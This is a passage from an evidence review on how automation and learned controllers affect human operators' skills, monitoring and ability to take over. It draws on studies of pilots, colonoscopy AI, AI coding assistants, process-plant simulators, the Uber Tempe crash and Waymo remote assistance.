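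People lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones, and more accuracy than speed. Earlier studies that Arthur and colleagues review also found that people forget fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, faster than continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target. Overlearning, which means practising well beyond first getting something right, seems to have the most influence on how much skill people retain.

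The estimate of −1.4 may overstate how much skill experienced operators would lose, because 88% of the results came from laboratory studies, and few experiments train people as thoroughly as years on the job. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews relied on fairly few studies, most of which had short gaps between training and test. The estimate for gaps of more than a year is therefore the least reliable, although it is the most relevant to a plant that needs help every two years.

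The people in these studies also stopped practicing the task completely. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which participants rehearsed it mentally. An operator who supervises an automated column still sees its trends every day and can think about what to do next, which may preserve some of the skill.

The experiments most similar to control-room work use simulated plants. Participants learn to run the process, stop, and return later for a test. *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) used such a task to study how well people retain a procedure under stress, as they would be in an emergency. *Adaptive transfer in work settings* (Frank and Kluge, 2017) tested whether people could solve a new problem with the skills they already had. Solving a new problem is more like handling an abnormal situation than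 repeating a learned procedure is, because a plant can automate the responses to familiar problems.

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) add that performance scores can miss part of the change in operators' skill. Two people may both keep a process on target, one by checking the right instruments and the other by reacting to alarms, and the difference may not show until something fails.

These experiments can help show which parts of a plant task people forget first. But their participants learned the task only for the study, so the experiments can't measure how much skill an operator with ten years' experience loses.

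### What airline pilots keep and lose

Pilots are the best-studied group of experts who supervise automation. *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill* (Lowy, 2011) reported that safety and industry officials feared more fatal accidents as pilots lost their hands-on instincts. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven et al., 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They averaged about 17,800 flying hours, and all had learned to fly by hand early in their careers. Only two still practised, at least sometimes, without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.

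In a study by Casner and colleagues, 16 pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. While arriving at an airport on autopilot, they missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots and 1 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. Flying the same phase by hand, with or without the flight director, they missed 18 of 96 speeds and 10 of 96 altitudes. They strayed off course only once. The study found no statistically significant effect of automation in this phase, but with so few pilots, the test could easily have missed a real one.

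Pilots had more trouble during a missed approach, when they have to abandon a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the computer that normally follows the route and asked the pilots to use radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 remembered how to tune a beacon, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six didn't fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. Only one pilot finished without any such error.

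The researchers then made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Got into difficulty | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags behind the true altitude | 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
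| Heading indicator is skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

Noticing a fault was evidently not enough to handle it. All five pilots who didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the others left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

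The division between manual and cognitive skill fits an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which researchers trained pilots and tested them before and after four months without flying. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills, but their cognitive skills deteriorated. Casner and colleagues had no earlier measurement of their own 16 pilots, so they had to infer the loss from the pilots' training and lack of recent practice. Some of the 16 may never have been good at diagnosing faults, and three said they hadn't received considerable training in it.

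Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated. But a pilot who was distracted on the day of the test would also make mistakes, without having lost any skill. The test was also harder than a real flight, because a real co-pilot would have pointed out errors and the one in the simulator was told not to.

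Other studies found a greater loss of hand-flying skill. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres without automation and found their performance below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. The findings probably differ partly because of the scoring. Casner and colleagues did not count a 200-foot drift as an error, but certification tests generally allow only 100 feet.

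In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots, captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, fly an instrument approach by hand. The long-haul pilots followed the approach path less precisely than the short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had already found a significant effect of practice and training among 57 Airbus pilots.

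Haslbeck and Hörmann's study is good evidence that lack of practice reduces precision. It is weaker evidence about how much of that lack is due to automation, which they blame in their subtitle. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they would get little practice at landing even without an autopilot. Together with Casner and colleagues' results, the study suggests that experienced pilots become less precise at the controls, but seldom enough to make a serious error. Their ability to navigate and to diagnose faults seems to decline more easily.

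### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus, crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The French investigation bureau BEA, in its final report of July 2012, reached a more specific conclusion than the one the crash is often cited to prove, that automation makes pilots forget how to fly.

The captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. In a stall, the wings no longer produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The airspeed readings were correct again within about a minute. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

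The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. An aircraft responds differently in thin air, so hand-flying experience near the ground would have helped only partly. The aircraft's design also misled them, because the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became extremely low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action appear to cause the stall.

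None of this shows that the co-pilots had lost a skill. The investigators had no earlier measurement of how well either of them could fly by hand at altitude, and the training records suggest that they had never properly learned to. Automation may still be partly responsible, because airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so pilots get almost no chance to learn this on ordinary flights. More practice at landing by hand would not have taught them this skill.

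The third fault in the 747 simulator resembled this accident, and the pilots' responses make it harder to blame the accident on a general loss of flying skill. The 16 pilots had also spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft, but 14 of them correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning. Only five also added thrust.

### Experienced doctors with an AI assistant

The best-known evidence about a learned system comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

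The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

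This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The fall in detection remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the groups of patients.

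There is reason for caution because detection was also lower in the examinations with AI. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% earlier, although that difference could be chance. Across 20 randomised trials that the researchers cite, AI raised detection by about eight points. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, we would expect their detection rate with AI to match or exceed the old rate. Either something else, such as the patients or the workload, lowered detection both with and without AI, or the doctors had become less careful even when using AI.

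The fall was also uneven, at 12.1 and 8.4 points in the two centres with the highest initial rates but only about 0.8 and 3.8 points in the other two. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, as the researchers acknowledge. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. These adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, but they were too rare for a reliable comparison.

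Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had practised for almost 28 years on average, and they still did nearly half their examinations without AI. A skill this well practised shouldn't fade noticeably in three months when doctors still use it so often. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A lapse in effort harms the patient just as much as lost ability, but a doctor could correct it much sooner.

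*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, argues instead that doctors who use detection software learn from it over time. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials, which could settle whether AI or something else caused the fall in Poland.

### Skills that never form

Beginners are easier to study, because researchers can assign them at random to learn with or without help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

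The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test. That is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the experiment, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

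Participants without AI hit a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and had to solve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Operators of an automated plant may face a similar problem, since a good controller prevents most of the small upsets a newcomer would learn from.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use in the screen recordings.

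| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

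Half of these 24 people scored about as well as the group without AI. But all 24 chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The groups in the table are also very small. The random assignment supports only the overall comparison between people with and without AI. Even there, the group without AI had a slight head start, because six of its members had full marks on a preliminary test of related knowledge, compared with three in the AI group.

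The experiment lasted about an hour, and its participants did not need to learn Trio for their jobs. It shows that people can finish a task with AI but learn less than they would without it. It does not show how far behind they would be after a year. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which do more of the work unprompted. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that such agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

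Studies of other tasks have had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase. People asked more often when help cost them less. As with the programmers, the people who asked may already have differed from those who didn't.

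Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and checked which qualified for supervised contests that forbid AI. The results fit the idea that people who use AI to support their practice acquire the skill and qualify, while those who use it to replace practice don't. Both groups can produce equally good work in ordinary online practice.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises the controlled experiments as showing that people perform better with AI, but that their ability without it stays flat or falls. It adds that these results depend heavily on how the interaction is designed, and that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. The experiments measure learning on a small scale, and the large usage datasets that AI companies collect don't show what anyone has learned.

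### What carries over to a control room

The finding that pilots retain their hand-flying skills offers only limited reassurance for process plants. A pilout who moves the controls sees the aircraft respond almost at once. An operator who opens a steam valve may wait an hour for the full effect, and has to remember earlier corrections and predict their combined result. Running a distillation column by hand is therefore a largely cognitive skill. If cognitive skills fade more than manual ones, as they do in pilots, the operators at Yokkaichi could lose more of their ability to adjust the two valves than one would expect of a manual skill.

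The skill of diagnosing faults should be vulnerable too. A lagging altimeter is much like a frozen level sensor, and almost a third of the pilots noticed the problem but didn't compare the instrument with the others. But plant operators often have hours where a pilot has minutes, and they can ask a colleague to check the tank. People forget start-up sequences quickly, and a written procedure can replace much of that memory, but it can't do the same for the skill needed to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

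The amount of skill decay can determine whether a more reliable controller reduces accidents or increases them. As a rough calculation, suppose operators botch a takeover whenever their performance falls below a fixed threshold, which at first happens in 2% of takeovers. If performance is normally distributed, a decay of d = −0.7 raises the share to about 9%, and d = −1.4 raises it to about 26%. If the new controller fails a tenth as often as the old one, accidents increase only if operators botch more than 20% of takeovers. Accidents would therefore fall by more than half with the smaller decay and rise by almost a third with the larger. The larger decay comes mostly from laboratory tasks that people had stopped doing altogether, so I expect experienced operators to be nearer the smaller one, but no plant data confirm this.

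I worry more about newcomers, who at Yokkaichi will start with a column that is already automated. They could learn something from the controller, since it found valve movements that the experienced operators hadn't thought of. But the programmers who learned well with AI mostly did so by asking for explanations, and the controller can't give any because it only outputs valve positions.

A company won't see this difference in its production figures, because the automation keeps the column's level on target whether or not anyone on the shift could do so by hand. To measure the difference, the company would have to give its operators the same simulated upset every year and record the results for experienced staff and newcomers separately.

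## Can people monitor a learned system and take over in time?

An operator who still knows how to run a distillation column by hand can lose control of it when the automatic controller goes wrong. To prevent this, the operator has to notice the problem, work out what the process is doing, and act before the process reaches a limit. Lack of practice makes each step harder, but skilled operators also fail when their attention is elsewhere, they have lost track of the process, or they have too little time.

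### Watching for something rare

Radar operators in the Second World War had to watch a screen for hours for faint, infrequent signals. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced their task with a large dial whose pointer jumped once a second. Volunteers watched the dial for two hours and had to report each double jump, which happened about 12 times every half-hour. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. Radar operators' efficiency also fell by about 10 to 15% within 30 minutes, and the military shortened their shifts.

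Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Later researchers also found it in semi-automated train driving and industrial process control. Mackworth's percentages don't transfer directly to a control room, where people can move about, talk to colleagues and rely on alarms. But a level sensor that freezes once in three years is a rarer event than a double jump every few minutes, and the sign of it, a trend line that has stopped jittering, is harder to see.

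People also check less carefully when a machine is already checking. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the automation detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

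After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the failures it missed than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the first group had automation that was consistently poor, so predictability may matter as much as quality. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This suggests that people who also had to steer and manage fuel moved their attention to those tasks because they thought it would do more good there.

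In a plant, that choice can look reasonable. If a controller needs help once in two years and the crew checks it every five minutes, they will make about 210,000 checks for every one that matters. They also have permits to sign and alarms to answer. A learned controller that performs steadily for months creates the conditions under which the participants' monitoring got worse, although a two-hour experiment can't show how much worse it would get over two years.

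### Seeing the readings without understanding them

An operator can look at the right screen and still be out of the loop. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which people solved navigation problems with help from an expert system, software that reasons from written rules. The help ranged from none to full automation. When the system failed, people had to make the decisions themselves.

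Participants who had been relying on the automation took longer to decide, and the slowdown was linked to lower situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening and what it implies. These effects were smaller among people who had kept more control over the decisions. Under full automation, participants still knew the basic facts of the problem but understood less well what the facts meant for their goal. Endsley and Kiris attributed this partly to a shift from active to passive processing, since a person can approve a route without relating the facts to one another, as they must when choosing one.

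Recognising the frozen sensor requires the same kind of understanding. An operator out of the loop could correctly report the tank's level and both flows without realising that the three figures can't all stay constant.

Professionals have these problems too. One classification of the 26 automation-related airline accidents and incidents mentioned earlier found loss of situation awareness in 58% of them. That figure covers only flights that went wrong, so it can't show how often pilots lose awareness on flights that end safely.

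### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided an operator's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation has a higher degree if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. For example, software that highlights an unusual trend in a plant is a lower degree of automation than software that diagnoses the fault and moves a valve.

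The experiments used very different tasks and rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers compared rankings. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation gives three pairs to compare. If performance after a failure is worse with the higher degree in two pairs and better in one, tau is (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33. Differences that weren't statistically significant counted as ties.

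| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people perceived it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

In experiments, more automation generally improved routine work but made failures harder to handle, a pattern known as the lumberjack effect. The results for workload and awareness had only borderline statistical significance, and individual experiments gave conflicting results.

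The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments where automation went from helping people analyse a situation to helping them choose an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. Judging by the results for each experiment, however, the second figure seems to come from only two of the six, both from Onnasch's own research group. If the boundary between analysing and choosing is real, it matters for learned systems, because a neural network that recognises a leaking pipe leaves the decision to the operator, while an RL policy that moves valves makes the decision itself.

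Tau measures how consistently performance fell but not how far, so it can't be used to estimate what share of takeovers operators would mishandle with a more reliable controller. Most of the experiments also used students performing tasks they had just learned.

### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how crews performed when something failed.

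The result fitted doubts that Jamieson and Skraaning already had. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list automation experiments going back to 1997, most of them in nuclear simulators. They also argue, as they had in an earlier exchange, that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks can't be scaled up to predict how people will perform in a plant.

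*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, raised five objections. The most important is that the automation, which helped crews follow a procedure for testing the plant's pressure relief system, kept working in the failure scenarios, where a relief valve malfunctioned. Good support might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the support itself stops or gives wrong advice.

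The study's measure of awareness is also open to question. Crews rated how important various plant parameters were, but Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. No method of measuring situation awareness is well established for process control, though, so a different one might have drawn criticism too. Wickens and colleagues also object that the study had only eight crews, didn't measure routine performance, and played down the operators' own ratings, in which they reported more out-of-the-loop problems with higher automation.

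Eight crews is a very small sample for showing that an effect is absent. In a simple comparison of two conditions, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference exceeded about one standard deviation. An effect half that size could still matter a great deal in a nuclear plant.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer all five objections and stand by the sceptical conclusion. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that researchers have used "failure" too loosely to test such predictions, and that some definitions are too narrow to cover real accidents.

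Other work in a complex setting gives the sceptics some support. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested different levels of automation in simulated railway signalling. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted running, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Consistent performance isn't necessarily good, but these results don't suggest that operators failed to cope when traffic was disrupted.

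The two sides may partly be describing different kinds of failure. If a pump breaks while the controller works correctly, automation can relieve the operator of routine adjustments and leave time to deal with the pump. If a sensor freezes and the policy acts on the false reading, the automation is part of the problem and may also have left the operator with a poor understanding of the tank's state. The nuclear study provides some evidence about failures like the broken pump but little about failures like the frozen sensor, and the laboratory experiments on the latter mostly lack experienced operators.

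### How long does a takeover take?

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving simulators. Typically, a car drives itself while the driver reads or plays a game, then sounds an alarm because the lane ahead is blocked. The takeover time runs from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering.

In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined results from 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from automated driving. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about 75 m. Individual averages ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

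A driver can respond quickly without understanding the situation, for example by grabbing the wheel as a reflex and then steering into a car in the next lane. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable steering. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took from 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency, so a designer who allowed for the average driver would leave the slowest ones far too little time.

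These experiments also make the task easier by using an alarm to tell the driver to take over. With partial automation, the driver is meant to watch the road continuously and intervene without being asked. Evidence on how well people do this is mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found many more glances away from the road when the automation was on, while others did not.

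Operators of process plants usually have much more time to take over than drivers do, so a delay that would kill a driver is usually harmless there. The tank with the frozen sensor takes 3 hours and 40 minutes to overflow. If its outlet pump stopped completely, the level would rise 3 m per hour and the tank would overflow in 44 minutes. Several countries design nuclear plants so that nobody has to act during the first 30 minutes of an accident.

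But the time starts when the fault occurs, and an operator may not notice the fault until much later. If nobody looks closely at the tank's trend for three hours, only 40 minutes remain to diagnose and correct the fault, and a call to a colleague at the other end of the site could take half of that.

Hours may not be enough even when everyone knows that something is wrong. In July 1994, lightning upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. The vessel kept filling, and about five hours after the lightning, escaping hydrocarbons exploded. Alarms had taken up much of the two operators' time. The UK Health and Safety Executive found that they had to deal with 275 in the last 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds. Their controls were conventional, but the false valve position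 misled them much as the frozen sensor would.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h with one operator on board, whose job was to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the software and the supervision.

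The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's developers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

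About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected that the car was going to hit the pedestrian. It did not brake at once because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. By the time the delay ended, braking within the permitted limit could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in such cases, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any driver to use.

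Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking system active. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car covered about 110 m in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds and then braked firmly, at 7 m/s², would have stopped in a little under 80 m. This assumes a person could have seen Herzberg about as early as the sensors did.

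The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and it called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. It had cameras in its cars but rarely reviewed the recordings.

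Watching a programme at the wheel was a serious breach of the operator's duties, and many people in her position would not have done it. But Uber had designed the software assuming that an attentive person would compensate for its weaknesses, even though the job involved hours in which the car usually needed no help. The one-second delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road, and Uber had no effective way to ensure this.

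### One person, many machines

Removing the operator from the vehicle makes supervision cheaper, because one person at a desk can help many machines. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, uses remote assistants who respond to requests from its cars, for example about whether a lane is closed, but don't steer. In February 2026, after questions from a US senator, the company said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars.

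The ratio of cars to assistants is safe only if few cars need help at once. In 2023, the chief executive of Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, said Cruise's cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time. At 3%, 20 cars would keep one assistant busy 60% of the time, while at 10% they would need two assistants.

An invented example shows what happens in between. A company has 300 cars and ten assistants, who take one minute to answer each request. On a normal day, each car drives for an hour between requests, so the fleet makes about five requests a minute, half of what the assistants can handle. If the requests arrive independently and at random, only about 4% have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is less than a second.

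Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. The ten assistants can answer ten requests a minute, so with 300 cars each car gets an answer once every 30 minutes. Of those 30 minutes, it drives for 20 and receives help for one. It spends the other nine waiting:

wait = cars ÷ answers per minute − driving time − help time = 300 ÷ 10 − 20 − 1 = 9 minutes

Ten cars join the queue each minute and each waits nine minutes, so 90 cars are stationary at any moment. The table shows how the queue would settle if the disruption lasted long enough.

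| Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars waiting | Cars receiving help | Cars driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Under 1 second | 0 | 5 | 295 |
| 20 minutes | 9 minutes | 90 | 10 | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 190 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 minutes | 24 minutes | 240 | 10 | 50 |

When requests come three times as often, a delay nobody would notice grows to nine minutes. To prevent long queues in the scenario in the last row, the company would need at least 50 assistants, about 45 of whom would be idle on a normal day. The real situation could be worse than the table suggests, because stationary cars block other cars, which then request help too.

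San Francisco had a disruption of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped in the street, some of them in junctions, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the resulting delays added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

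This is the company's own account, and the number of successful crossings doesn't show how many cars were stuck or for how long. The account does confirm that the bottleneck was at least partly human. The cars could mostly handle a dark junction on their own, and asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution for a single car, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars asked at once.

Asking for help was also the safer behaviour. The robotaxi in the Cruise collision moved off without asking anyone. Remote assistants can help only if a machine detects that it needs them or somebody else raises the alarm. A company can shorten its queue of requests by having the machines ask less often, but this may remove some requests that mattered.

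Plants that put several units under one operator have the same problem, because a power dip or a loss of cooling water can affect all the units at once. Suppose a dip stops the outlet pumps on ten tanks like the one described earlier while liquid continues to flow in, and each tank needs 15 minutes of the operator's attention. The tanks overflow after 44 minutes, so the operator can start work on only three before then, and the high-level switches will have to shut off the feed to the other seven.

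## What can keep human intervention effective, or make it unnecessary?

A company needs to prepare long before a power dip leaves one operator with ten tanks filling at once. It can give operators practice, better displays and a regular share of the work, or it can change the plant so that nobody has to act quickly, for instance by making the plant stop automatically.

According to Bainbridge, whether an operator or an automatic system should respond to a failure depends largely on how fast the failure develops and how much a shutdown costs. If stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. Otherwise, an operator can handle a process that tolerates several minutes of neglect, because that leaves time to work out what is happening. With less time, the operator needs responses drilled so thoroughly that they take little thought, and automation has to perform some of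 the steps if there are too many for one person. When a failure does its damage within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, whatever it costs. If engineers can't build a reliable one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process.

Operators can shut down a distillation column if they accept lost product and an awkward restart, but a person or a machine has to keep flying an airliner at cruising altitude. The closest an aircraft can come to a shutdown is an automatic emergency landing, which still requires flying to a runway. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, can do this in some small aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated.

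### Running the plant by hand

Bainbridge suggests having operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This exercises their manual skill and gives them up-to-date knowledge of the plant.

Regular practice at manual control may use little extra steam. If five crews at Yokkaichi each ran the distillation column by hand for four hours a month, it would be under manual control for 20 of about 730 hours, or 2.7% of the time. If Yokogawa's claim of a 40% steam saving is right, manual control uses two-thirds more of that steam than the learned controller does, so the practice would raise consumption of that steam by about 1.8%.

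The evidence for having operators regularly take manual control comes mainly from pilots, whose precision depended more on recent practice than on total experience. Practice sessions would also leave gaps, because crews will sensibly schedule them when the plant is running normally. Operators would practise holding a stable column steady and learn little about handling one that has lost its steam supply.

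### Simulators and refresher courses

Operators can practise handling upsets on simulators. Bainbridge writes that a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. A picture of the control panel is enough only for practising how to spot faults that are visible at a single glance. To practise spotting the frozen level sensor, operators would need a simulator whose display changes over time, because the clue is a trend that has stopped moving.

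Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, compared four kinds of refresher in two studies, each with 68 people who had learned to start up a simulated plant. People who practised the start-up again, or demonstrated it, kept the skill. People who rehearsed it mentally or took a test on the procedure remembered the steps, but their ability to carry them out declined moderately.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, followed this up with three studies of 80 engineering students each. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated waste-water plant. They had three or four minutes to complete the 13 steps. A week later, three-quarters had a refresher of about half an hour. One group practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another did it once as a test, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.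 A third did written exercises, such as putting the steps in order. In the third week, everyone started the plant without help.

The table shows the average share of possible mistakes that each group made in this final start-up.

| Refresher | Steps in a fixed order | Last steps depend on a temperature | Two procedures at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
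| One start-up as a test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Four practice start-ups | 26% | 35% | 35% |

Practice worked best in each study, but its advantage over the single test was statistically significant only in the second. In that study, the refreshers taken together did not significantly reduce mistakes. The students who had done written exercises produced less than one litre of purified gas on average, compared with about 350 after their training, so hardly any of them got the plant running. Knowing a list of steps seems to help little when the right step depends on the state of the plant.

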